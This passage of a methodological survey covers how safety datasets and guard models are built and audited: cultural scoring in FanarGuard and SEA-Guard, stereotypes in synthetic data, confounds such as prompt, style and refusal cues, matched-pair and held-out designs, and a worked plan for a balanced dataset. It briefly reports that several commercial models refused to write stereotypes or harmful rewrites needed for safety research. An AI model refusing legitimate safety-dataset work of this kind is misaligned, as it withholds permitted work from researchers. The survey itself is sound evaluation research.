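FanarGuard, a filter for Arabic and English, gives each response one score for safety and another for cultural fit. The frog-meat answer can then be rated safe but culturally wrong, and an operator can decide how much weight to give each score. This avoids the difficulty in SEA-SafeguardBench, where one label has to cover danger, offence and disagreement. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter now checks the inputs and outputs of Qatar's national AI platform.

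To create training data for the cultural score, Fatehkia and colleagues had models write 22,264 prompts on contested topics such as gender roles and religion. Other models answered them under instructions that steered them towards either norms common in Arab and Middle Eastern societies or Western norms. Four language models then rated the answers. The safety score is the average of their ratings, while the cultural score is the lowest rating.

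Steering is an efficient way to get contrasting answers to the same question, but it means the badly scored answers come mostly from models told to sound Western. Those answers may share phrases about personal choice or individual rights, and a filter could learn to penalise these phrases even in inoffensive answers. The researchers also defined culture by its sharpest contrasts with the West and deliberately left out differences among Arab societies, so the score cannot represent a norm on which Moroccans and Saudis differ.

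Fatehkia and colleagues report that the filter FanarGuard agrees with people more closely than people agree with each other, but their results only partly support this. The largest version was off by 0.79 points on average, barely better than the 0.80 for a human annotator. Its intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was worse, at 0.54 against 0.64. The comparison also favours the filter, because the researchers compared it with the average of all three annotators, which is a steadier target than the average of the other two that they used for each annotator.

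The model judges whose ratings trained the filter did worse than the filter itself, with an average error of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.38. They had agreed closely with one another on the training data (0.85), although that figure measures the reliability of their pooled ratings on different text. Close agreement among models doesn't guarantee that their ratings match those of the people they replace.

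### Synthetic local data and prompts without responses

SEA-Guard, from much of the same team as SEA-SafeguardBench, is trained on 870,000 synthetic samples per language. A model trained on Southeast Asian text wrote the prompts, following detailed guidelines and role-playing a person of a given country, age and sex. Four models wrote the responses, and a model run repeatedly assigned the labels. The guidelines are meant to capture distinctions that translation misses. For example, people bathe Buddha images at the start of the Songkran new year festival in Myanmar but at the end of it in Thailand.

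Tasawong and colleagues then had 32 native speakers check 100 samples each. They rated 79.5% as high quality and another 12.3% as correctly labelled but awkwardly written. The remaining 8.2% were poor in both labelling and writing. Most of those were in Burmese, a language that guards already handle badly, and their text sometimes switched to Thai or English.

On the cultural tests, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on responses, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for ShieldGemma. The gain on responses is large, but the training data and the benchmark use the same three labels and share several authors, so SEA-Guard may have learned this team's policy on sensitive content as well as facts about the region. An independent benchmark with different rules would help separate the two.

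RabakBench contains no generated responses, so no outside model's assumptions enter through a stored answer. Its prompts come from online forums and reflect safety concerns in Singapore. But as Tasawong and colleagues point out, forum posts are mostly people talking to each other, not asking a chatbot for something. And once a target model answers the prompts, the assumptions of that model and its judge enter the evaluation.

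### Stereotypes in prompts

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a social group, and prompts alone can contain one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a prompt for another joke about Jews. For an Indian setting, it might become a prompt for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. The rewrite keeps the kind of harm the same, as intended, but the model rewriting the prompt has to select a group that Indians make jokes about. That assumption is in the dataset before any model responds to the prompt.

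Stereotypes can also be hard for guard models to detect because they often sound friendly. In an example from SEA-Guard, a prompt asks for text that treats everyone in Indonesia as Muslim, and the response praises the country's harmony and unity in faith. ShieldGemma did not flag the prompt. The response contains no insult or threat, but it excludes the millions of Indonesians who are not Muslim.

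### Stereotypes that models write

*AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025) collected stereotypes from both people and language models, which allows a rough comparison. 107 volunteers from Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal supplied 1,163 stereotypes. More than two thirds were from Nigeria, and most lived in cities. The researchers then gave the volunteers' stereotypes to language models as examples, and the models generated another 3,917.

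| Subject | Collected from people | Generated by models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 29% | 9% |
| Age | 19% | 11% |
| Profession | 16% | 33% |
| Ethnicity | 16% | 36% |
| Religion | 15% | 9% |
| Other | 4% | 2% |

The generated part is more specific than the human part and deals much more with ethnicity and profession. Volunteers called young people careless or lazy, while the models claimed, for example, that Nigerian university students always cheat in exams. Le Beux and colleagues regard this as added nuance that stays true to the culture. They may be right, but nobody has yet established that people in these countries hold the generated beliefs. Team members removed obvious failures, and fuller validation is still under way. Because a model asked for stereotypes may well invent some, the researchers kept the two parts separate and used only the human part to test models.

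The test compared the probability a model assigns to a stereotype, such as "Women are caring", with the probability it assigns to the opposite, "Women are uncaring". A model with no preference would give the stereotype the higher probability in half the pairs. Nine of the eleven models did so significantly more often, in 63% to 78% of pairs, with Llama 3.2 3B the highest. The other two, trained on financial and biomedical text, showed no significant preference.

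This probably overstates how much the models stereotype particular groups. "Uncaring" is a rarer word than "caring", so a model might assign a higher probability to the sentence with "caring" whoever it was about. Many of the opposites also add the word "not", and longer sentences tend to be less probable. Comparing the same descriptions across several groups would control for both. The results for ethnicity, the most distinctively African part of the dataset, were less consistent than those for age and profession.

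Refusals also limit which models can be used to write stereotypes for safety datasets. Le Beux and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 because GPT-5, Claude and Gemini wouldn't write negative stereotypes, and Joshi and colleagues chose Mixtral partly because it doesn't refuse to adapt harmful samples. What these generators treat as a stereotype may differ from what the models under test treat as one.

### What developers report and what remains a suspicion

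*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 AI practitioners and 10 responsible AI experts, all at US organisations. Many practitioners said that synthetic data failed to depict smaller populations accurately. One expert was wary of using it in evaluation at all, because a test that represents minorities badly can give false confidence in a model's safety.

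One practitioner was generating prompts about social identities to test a model for stereotypes, and happened to notice that every response was about tacos. The cause was a fault in the pipeline rather than the generating model. The pipeline was inserting a single example that mentioned Mexican food everywhere, and this overrode the other instructions. Most of the practitioners checked their data only by looking through some of it, which would catch thousands of responses about tacos but probably not a mild tendency to make one group sound poor or devout.

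These interviews record what people noticed, so they can't show how common stereotypes are in synthetic data. The measurements address related questions. AfriStereo measures the probability models assign to sentences. FanarGuard's benchmark measures how often generated responses break norms, and a response can break a norm without stereotyping anyone. Chehbouni and colleagues found that a chatbot refused far more harmless prompts about some groups than about others, but this result concerns a model's behaviour after training.

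None of these studies counts the stereotypes in the stored responses of a safety dataset. Such responses plausibly contain stereotypes, since the models that wrote the responses are related to models that prefer stereotyped sentences. A guard trained on the responses could also learn to treat those stereotypes as safe if annotators miss them in otherwise helpful answers, but this is more speculative.

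### Whether judges adapt to local context

One possible remedy is to tell the judge about the place where a model will be used. This could include facts, such as what a slang term means, or norms, such as a rule that requests about alcohol are unsafe.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested whether giving 13 LLM judges background facts improved their judgments. On 194 English prompts about slang and events too recent for the judges to know, a short explanation raised the average F1 by 0.06. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require niche local knowledge, explanations gave no consistent benefit. The researchers think that most of the judges already knew the regional terms. If so, the judges' errors on these prompts have some other cause, which more background information won't fix.

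Cultural norms are harder to supply to a judge model than facts, because judge models strongly tend to apply their built-in boundary between safe and unsafe. A judge may correctly identify what a request about wine involves, be told that alcohol is forbidden, and still label the request safe.

Tasawong and colleagues tried a milder version on SEA-SafeguardBench. They named the country and asked three models to consider its norms without describing them, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The table shows the change in AUPRC on the content-generation subset.

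| Text to classify | Gemma-SEA-LION 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, English | +3.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Prompts, local languages | +7.3 | −2.7 | −1.5 |
| Responses, English | +2.3 | +0.2 | +2.8 |
| Responses, local languages | +3.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Only SEA-LION, which had extra training on Southeast Asian text, improved throughout. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that an instruction to consider culture helps only a model that already has regional knowledge. The comparison included only one such model, so the evidence is weak, but the conclusion fits the other results. The instruction also can't resolve cases on which the annotators disagreed, which make up an unknown share of the sensitive items in this subset.

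## Tests and designs that separate harm from confounds

To find confounds that rechecking the labels would miss, a researcher can train a classifier without the evidence that ought to determine the label. The classifier predicts the response label from the prompt alone, from the response's length alone, or from surface style such as punctuation and lists. If one of these baselines does well, a guard model could also score well on the dataset by relying on the same cue.

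### Scoring a baseline with ROC-AUC

The usual measure for such a baseline is ROC-AUC, the AUC of earlier sections. A classifier gives each response a score, and a threshold turns the scores into verdicts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful responses but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random safe one, with ties counting as half:

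AUC = P(s_h > s_s) + ½ × P(s_h = s_s)

Here s_h is the score of the harmful response and s_s the score of the safe one. As before, 0.5 is chance. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the share of responses that are harmful, so researchers can compare datasets where that share differs.

For a yes-or-no feature, AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the feature's rates in the two groups. In one test sample from BeaverTails, 5.1% of the safe responses and 0.6% of the harmful ones open with a stock refusal. Treating a refusal as a sign of safety gives

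AUC = 0.5 + (0.051 − 0.006) / 2 ≈ 0.523

That is close to chance, yet about 49 of the 54 refusals in the sample are safe. A rare feature can therefore have a low AUC and still predict the label almost every time it appears. This means a low baseline doesn't rule out a confound, although a high one is still a warning. For rare cues, a controlled test is more informative, such as the one in which Feng and colleagues added refusals to harmful responses.

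### An audit of three datasets

The BeaverTails sample comes from *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, an October 2026 audit that ran these baselines on three datasets. Four existing models turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For the prompt-only baseline, a simple classifier checked whether a prompt's embedding was closer to the average for safe responses or for harmful ones. The style baseline used 12 features of the response, including length, punctuation, capital letters, list formatting and refusal openings.

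The audit also built a controlled subset of each dataset. It kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and harmful responses, and only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one harmful response. For Aegis 2.0, it kept the responses that a jury of models had labelled, but did not match them by prompt.

| What the classifier used | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
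| Prompt only, full dataset | 0.679–0.731 | 0.741–0.831 | 0.642–0.670 |
| Prompt only, controlled subset | 0.522–0.548 | 0.500 | 0.621–0.649 |
| Response length, controlled subset | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| 12 style features, controlled subset | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Response embedding, controlled subset | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, a classifier that saw only the prompts reached an AUC of up to 0.831 across four embedding models. A guard model with an AUC of 0.8 on this dataset might therefore have learned only which prompts tend to get harmful responses.

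Matching harmful and safe responses by prompt removes the prompt's information about the label. In the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, every prompt appears once with each label, so the prompt-only AUC must be exactly 0.500. The AUC for BeaverTails stays slightly higher, probably because a prompt with two harmful responses and one safe one counts as mixed, so the prompt still partly predicts the label.

Matching the prompts doesn't remove differences in style between the responses. The 12 style features still reach 0.640 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the prompts are identical across the two labels. This probably underestimates what style reveals, because the features leave out vocabulary, which helps a lot in identifying a response's author. The response embedding does better than the style features on all three datasets, but it can contain style as well as harm, so the difference between the two rows doesn't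 measure how much the classifier learned about harm.

The Aegis 2.0 column is harder to interpret. Its prompt-only score barely falls because nobody matched its prompts. The subset also probably excludes the 5,200 refusals that Gemma wrote, since only 0.8% of the subset's safe responses open with a refusal, compared with 2.0% of its harmful ones. The full dataset may therefore have a stronger style confound than the subset, which scored 0.615.

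A classifier with an AUC well above chance can also be useless as a filter. One of the audit's simpler classifiers had an AUC of 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but at a threshold that let through about 5% of the harmful responses, it accepted only 17% of the safe ones.

### Why keeping prompts apart isn't enough

The audit's training and test data had no prompts in common. The prompt-only scores on the full datasets were still high, because different prompts can share a topic, and some topics get harmful responses more often than others.

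Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are about weapons and 80% of their responses are harmful, while the other half are about tax and 20% of theirs are. A classifier that gives every weapons prompt a high score and every tax prompt a low one has

AUC = 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

It would get this score on prompts it had never seen. The same happens with sources. Mishra and colleagues kept their training and test prompts apart, but the link between source and label is the same in both sets.

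Prompt-matched pairs solve this because each pair contains one safe and one harmful response to the same prompt. But matching discards most of the data. The audit's matched subsets contain 39% of the distinct responses in BeaverTails and 15% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Even fewer prompts have both kinds of response when the models are safer. In the seven-model corpus of Mishra and colleagues, only 491 of the 6,000 prompts (8%) had responses with both labels.

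A prompt whose responses all have the same label can't supply a pair, so matching also leaves out the most and least dangerous prompts. A matched set therefore can't be used to measure how often a model fails.

When matching discards some prompts, a dataset builder can measure how unusual the kept prompts are by training a classifier to tell them from the discarded ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used this kind of test on training and evaluation prompts. As a baseline, it split the training prompts in half at random and got an AUC of 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected for two samples from the same population. A much higher AUC for kept against discarded prompts would mean that results on the matched set may not carry over to the rest. Publishing the discarded prompts takes little effort and lets others run the test.

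### Several generators, each with both labels

Matching by prompt doesn't control who wrote each response, so authorship can still predict the label. Having each generator supply equal numbers of responses with each label fixes this, as in the balanced dataset from the earlier generator-by-label example.

Two versions of one model count as different generators. Sun and colleagues could tell responses by the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from those by its chat version 96.8% of the time. If a dataset took its harmful responses from the base version and its safe ones from the chat version, a classifier could still separate nearly all of them by recognizing which version wrote each one. Using new prompts doesn't remove this confound either. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on four models' responses to one collection of prompts, and the classifiers still identified the right model at least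 88% of the time on three other collections.

Changing a model's sampling settings doesn't add much variety to its responses, so one model at five temperatures is a poor substitute for five models. When the same researchers tried to identify which of five temperatures had produced a response, they succeeded 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The balance must also hold after any later selection of responses. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for models that read both images and text. They had nine models answer each of 53,101 queries so that no single style would dominate. For each query, they labeled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random one of the other eight as rejected. If one model won half the time, it would write 50% of the preferred responses but only about 6% of the rejected ones, so its style would again predict the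 label.

The main cost of this design is the extra sampling that safer models need.

### Forcing harmful responses by steering

A builder can avoid some of that sampling with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations during generation to push the text towards a chosen trait. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo models towards unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They estimated each vector from 128 pairs of contrasting examples and tried ten steering strengths.

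Stronger steering made the responses less diverse, mostly by making them more similar to each other. In seven of the eight combinations of model and trait, diversity across the whole set fell as steering grew stronger, with correlations as low as −0.93. For two of the traits, the variety of words within a response hardly changed, so someone reading a few responses one at a time would probably miss the decline. Steering can also add a length confound, since the smaller model mostly wrote less under stronger steering and the larger one wrote more.

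Deshpande and colleagues then trained detectors on the steered responses and tested them on ordinary data. Of 136 steered datasets, 41 produced a better detector than responses obtained by prompting the model to misbehave. The best steered dataset beat prompting for three of the four traits, but no steered dataset did for toxicity. This comparison favours steering, because each trait had at least 28 steered runs and only one prompting run. Steered datasets that showed a trait most strongly tended to train worse detectors, and the researchers recommend tuning for a combination of trait strength, coherence and diversity.

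The experiment has its own confound. Steered text replaced only the bad examples, so any trace of steering appeared under one label. The prompted baseline has a similar problem. Anyone using steering to build a paired dataset should also steer the safe responses, in the opposite direction, and check whether a classifier can still detect the difference in style.

### Holding out a generator

A classifier's score on generators seen in training can't show how much it relies on patterns specific to those generators. A researcher can check this by training the classifier on responses from all generators but one, testing it on responses from the one left out, and repeating this for each generator. Fomin did the same with prompt datasets, leaving out one at a time, and found a performance gap that ordinary testing had hidden.

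A held-out dataset may still contain responses from a model that also wrote some of the training data. In the October 2026 audit, a simple classifier fitted on PKU-SafeRLHF reached an AUC of 0.608 to 0.641 on BeaverTails, slightly better than one fitted on BeaverTails itself (0.588 to 0.622). One fitted on Aegis 2.0 reached only 0.532 to 0.560. Alpaca-7B wrote all of the BeaverTails responses and some of those in PKU-SafeRLHF, which could explain why the PKU-SafeRLHF classifier transferred better. But PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails also have similar labelling rules, and the Aegis subset was smaller, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the shared model.

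Evaluators should hold out related models together when training a classifier. Sun and colleagues identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote a response only 59.8% of the time, so training a classifier on one size exposes it to much of the others' style.

Holding out one generator at a time needs one training run per generator, each with less data. The result can also be hard to interpret, because a lower score on the held-out generator might mean that the classifier relied on style, or that that generator's harmful responses are subtler and would be difficult for any classifier.

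### Human-written responses

People can write both the harmful and harmless halves of each pair, which removes the stylistic patterns of language models. This is slow, and someone has to write the harmful text. Writers also have their own habits, so each writer should produce examples of both labels, just as each model should when models write the pairs. In use, a guard model mostly classifies model-written text, so a good score on human writing may not carry over to deployment.

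In *SURE* (2026), language models write at least two responses to each prompt, aiming for particular safety scores, and crowdworkers correct or delete any false statements before scoring the responses. This is cheaper than writing from scratch and keeps factual errors from influencing the safety score. It could add a different confound, though, because signs of human editing would predict the label if harmful responses needed more correction than safe ones. Storing the text from before and after correction would let others check for this.

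Writing test sentences by hand is most practical for small, narrow tests. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses two human-written sets of 15 to 18 sentences each, one in which every sentence declines a request and one in which every sentence agrees with the user. Any large difference between a guard's scores within a set must come from the wording. One guard gave an apologetic refusal a safety score of 0.98 but gave a refusal that mentioned unsafe conversations a score of 0.41, low enough to classify it as unsafe.

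### Changing one feature at a time

Pinneri and Louizos also tested six guards on paraphrased responses, counting how often at least one paraphrase of a response changed the guard's verdict. This happened to fewer than 1% of the responses that a guard had confidently called safe, but to 36% to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. The second range probably comes from few responses, since several of the rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked that their meaning hadn't changed, so it may have missed changes in meaning that made some of the new verdicts correct.

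They then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. When the target was the average of the guard's own scores, the scores drifted towards "safe". This made verdicts change less often, because a guard that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent, but it lowered accuracy. A more cautious target, set near the main cluster of scores, worked better. For IBM's Granite Guardian 8B, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 27.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 80.8% to 82.9%.

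The improvement carried over only partly to styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Granite Guardian changed 16.7% of its confident "unsafe" verdicts, down from 20.0%, but 26.9% of its confident "safe" ones, up from 18.9%.

A test that changes only the wording should therefore come with one that changes only the harm, and with it the correct verdict. In a text dataset, an editor could remove the usable steps from a harmful response and keep its tone and length. Wu and colleagues did something similar with images, building a dataset of 10,115 pairs in which the same question is safe with one image and unsafe with another, so the text can't reveal the label. Because editing software leaves traces, they edited some images to make a safe query unsafe and others to make an unsafe query safe. This prevents the traces from revealing the label only if the two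 directions produce similar numbers of pairs.

Rewriting a response with a language model has a comparable problem, because the model changes more than the feature a researcher wants to study. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that a model told to change only a text's sentiment would also fix its typos. Their solution is to rewrite twice. They compare the rewritten text with a second rewrite that changes the feature back, and leave the original out of the comparison:

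effect = score(rewrite) − score(rewrite of the rewrite)

Suppose a guard gives a blunt response a harm score of 0.80. A polite rewrite scores 0.65, and rewriting that version back into blunt language gives 0.72. Comparing the polite version with the original would suggest that politeness lowers the score by 0.15. Comparing it with the second rewrite gives an effect of 0.07, with the other 0.08 attributed to general tidying.

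The method assumes that the rewriting model tidies equally in both directions and that tidying has the same effect on polite and blunt text. Reber and colleagues developed it for reward models, whose scores have no fixed limits. The second assumption is less plausible for a guard's probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The method also needs two rewrites per response and a model that will rewrite harmful text. Wu and colleagues used open models for their edits because commercial ones may refuse. Adding a fixed sentence, as Feng and colleagues did, requires no rewriting but can test only features that a sentence can express.

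### Fresh responses and better records

Stored responses become outdated as models change. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (August 2026) still tested a new classifier on BeaverTails, whose responses came from a small 2023 model. Anyone who has the prompts can collect new responses from current models, but each new response needs a new label.

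*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) gave each model response the label of its source prompt. It ran 1,400 items from JailbreakBench and AILuminate on four recent models, with four attack methods and two temperatures. After failed runs, 42,899 responses remained. If GPT-5.4 refused a harmful request, the record still counted as harmful, and a judge that correctly called the refusal safe would be marked wrong. The test therefore rewards judging the prompt, even though the responses are new.

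Relabelling is the most laborious part of regenerating a dataset. Scores on the old and new versions also aren't comparable unless someone runs the same guard models on both.

Good records make most of these checks possible and take almost no effort to keep while building the dataset. Mishra and colleagues store each response's label with the model that wrote it, the source of the prompt and the prompt's own label. A fuller record would add the model's version, the system prompt, the temperature, the number of attempts and who or what assigned the label.

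Aegis 2.0 shows why the source of a label matters. Its responses inherited the human annotators' verdict only when that verdict was "safe", so all the responses with human labels are safe. A researcher who kept only the human labels, trusting them more than model labels, would have no harmful responses.

### A worked plan

Suppose a small team wants a dataset that can test both chatbots and guard models. It makes one file with 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones on the same topics, and a second file with labelled responses, each linked to its prompt.

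To fill the response file, the team picks four generators from different model families and randomly assigns 75 harmful prompts to each. Each generator answers its prompts ten times. If every answer has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that a prompt gets both labels is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

That gives about 30 usable prompts per generator, or 120 pairs from 3,000 responses. In each pair, the same model wrote both responses to the same prompt. The real yield would be lower, because some prompts draw harmful answers more often than others. If half the prompts never got a harmful answer and the other half got one 10% of the time, only about 24 prompts per generator would qualify. A generator whose answers are harmful 1.5% of the time would need 34 attempts per prompt, instead of ten, to yield about 30 usable prompts.

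| Contents of the response file | Per generator | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, harmful response | 30 | 120 |
| Harmful prompt, safe refusal | 15 | 60 |
| Harmful prompt, safe response that doesn't refuse | 15 | 60 |
| Copies of the above with a refusal sentence added | 60 | 240 |
| Copies of the above with a neutral sentence added | 60 | 240 |
| Harmless prompt, helpful answer | 15 | 60 |
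| Harmless prompt, refusal | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 210 | 840 |

If all the safe responses to harmful prompts were refusals and none of the harmful ones were, a refusal detector would have an AUC of 1. Replacing half of the safe refusals with other safe responses lowers this to 0.75, so refusals still partly predict the label. Adding the same refusal to copies of both safe and harmful responses addresses the remaining confound. The added refusal can't reveal the label, and a guard that relies on refusals will change its verdicts on the copies.

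Each harmless prompt has one answer and one refusal, both labelled safe. The team uses these prompts only to count false alarms. Pooling them with the matched pairs would make the label predictable from the prompt again.

A judge model can screen the 3,000 responses for likely pairs, but two people should label each of the 360 responses that aren't copies. That takes 720 judgements, plus time to settle disagreements. The labelers should also check a sample of the responses that the judge model classified as safe, since any harmful response it missed would otherwise never enter the dataset.

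Before testing any guard, the team runs the baselines on the 240 matched responses. The prompt-only AUC must be 0.5, and any other value means there is a mistake in the matching. With 240 responses, the length and style baselines have a margin of error of about ±0.07, so they could miss a confound as weak as the one in BeaverTails (AUC 0.561).

For the held-out test, the team trains a simple classifier on three generators (90 pairs) and tests it on the fourth (30 pairs). It compares the result with an ordinary split that tests on 30 pairs drawn from all four. With 30 pairs, the share that the classifier ranks correctly can be off by up to 18 points, so the test would detect only a large dependence on the generator. Because the 840 responses come from 180 prompts, the team should calculate its margins by resampling prompts instead of responses, as *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* did.

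The prompt file keeps all 300 harmful prompts, including the 180 that didn't produce a pair, so the matching doesn't distort a chatbot's failure rate. Because every chatbot answers the same prompts, the team can compare two of them with McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where one chatbot failed and the other didn't. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* also used this test. Suppose one chatbot fails on 30 prompts and another on 20, and they share 15 of these failures. That leaves 15 failures against 5, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the two were equally safe. If the team treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the same failure rates would give about 14%.
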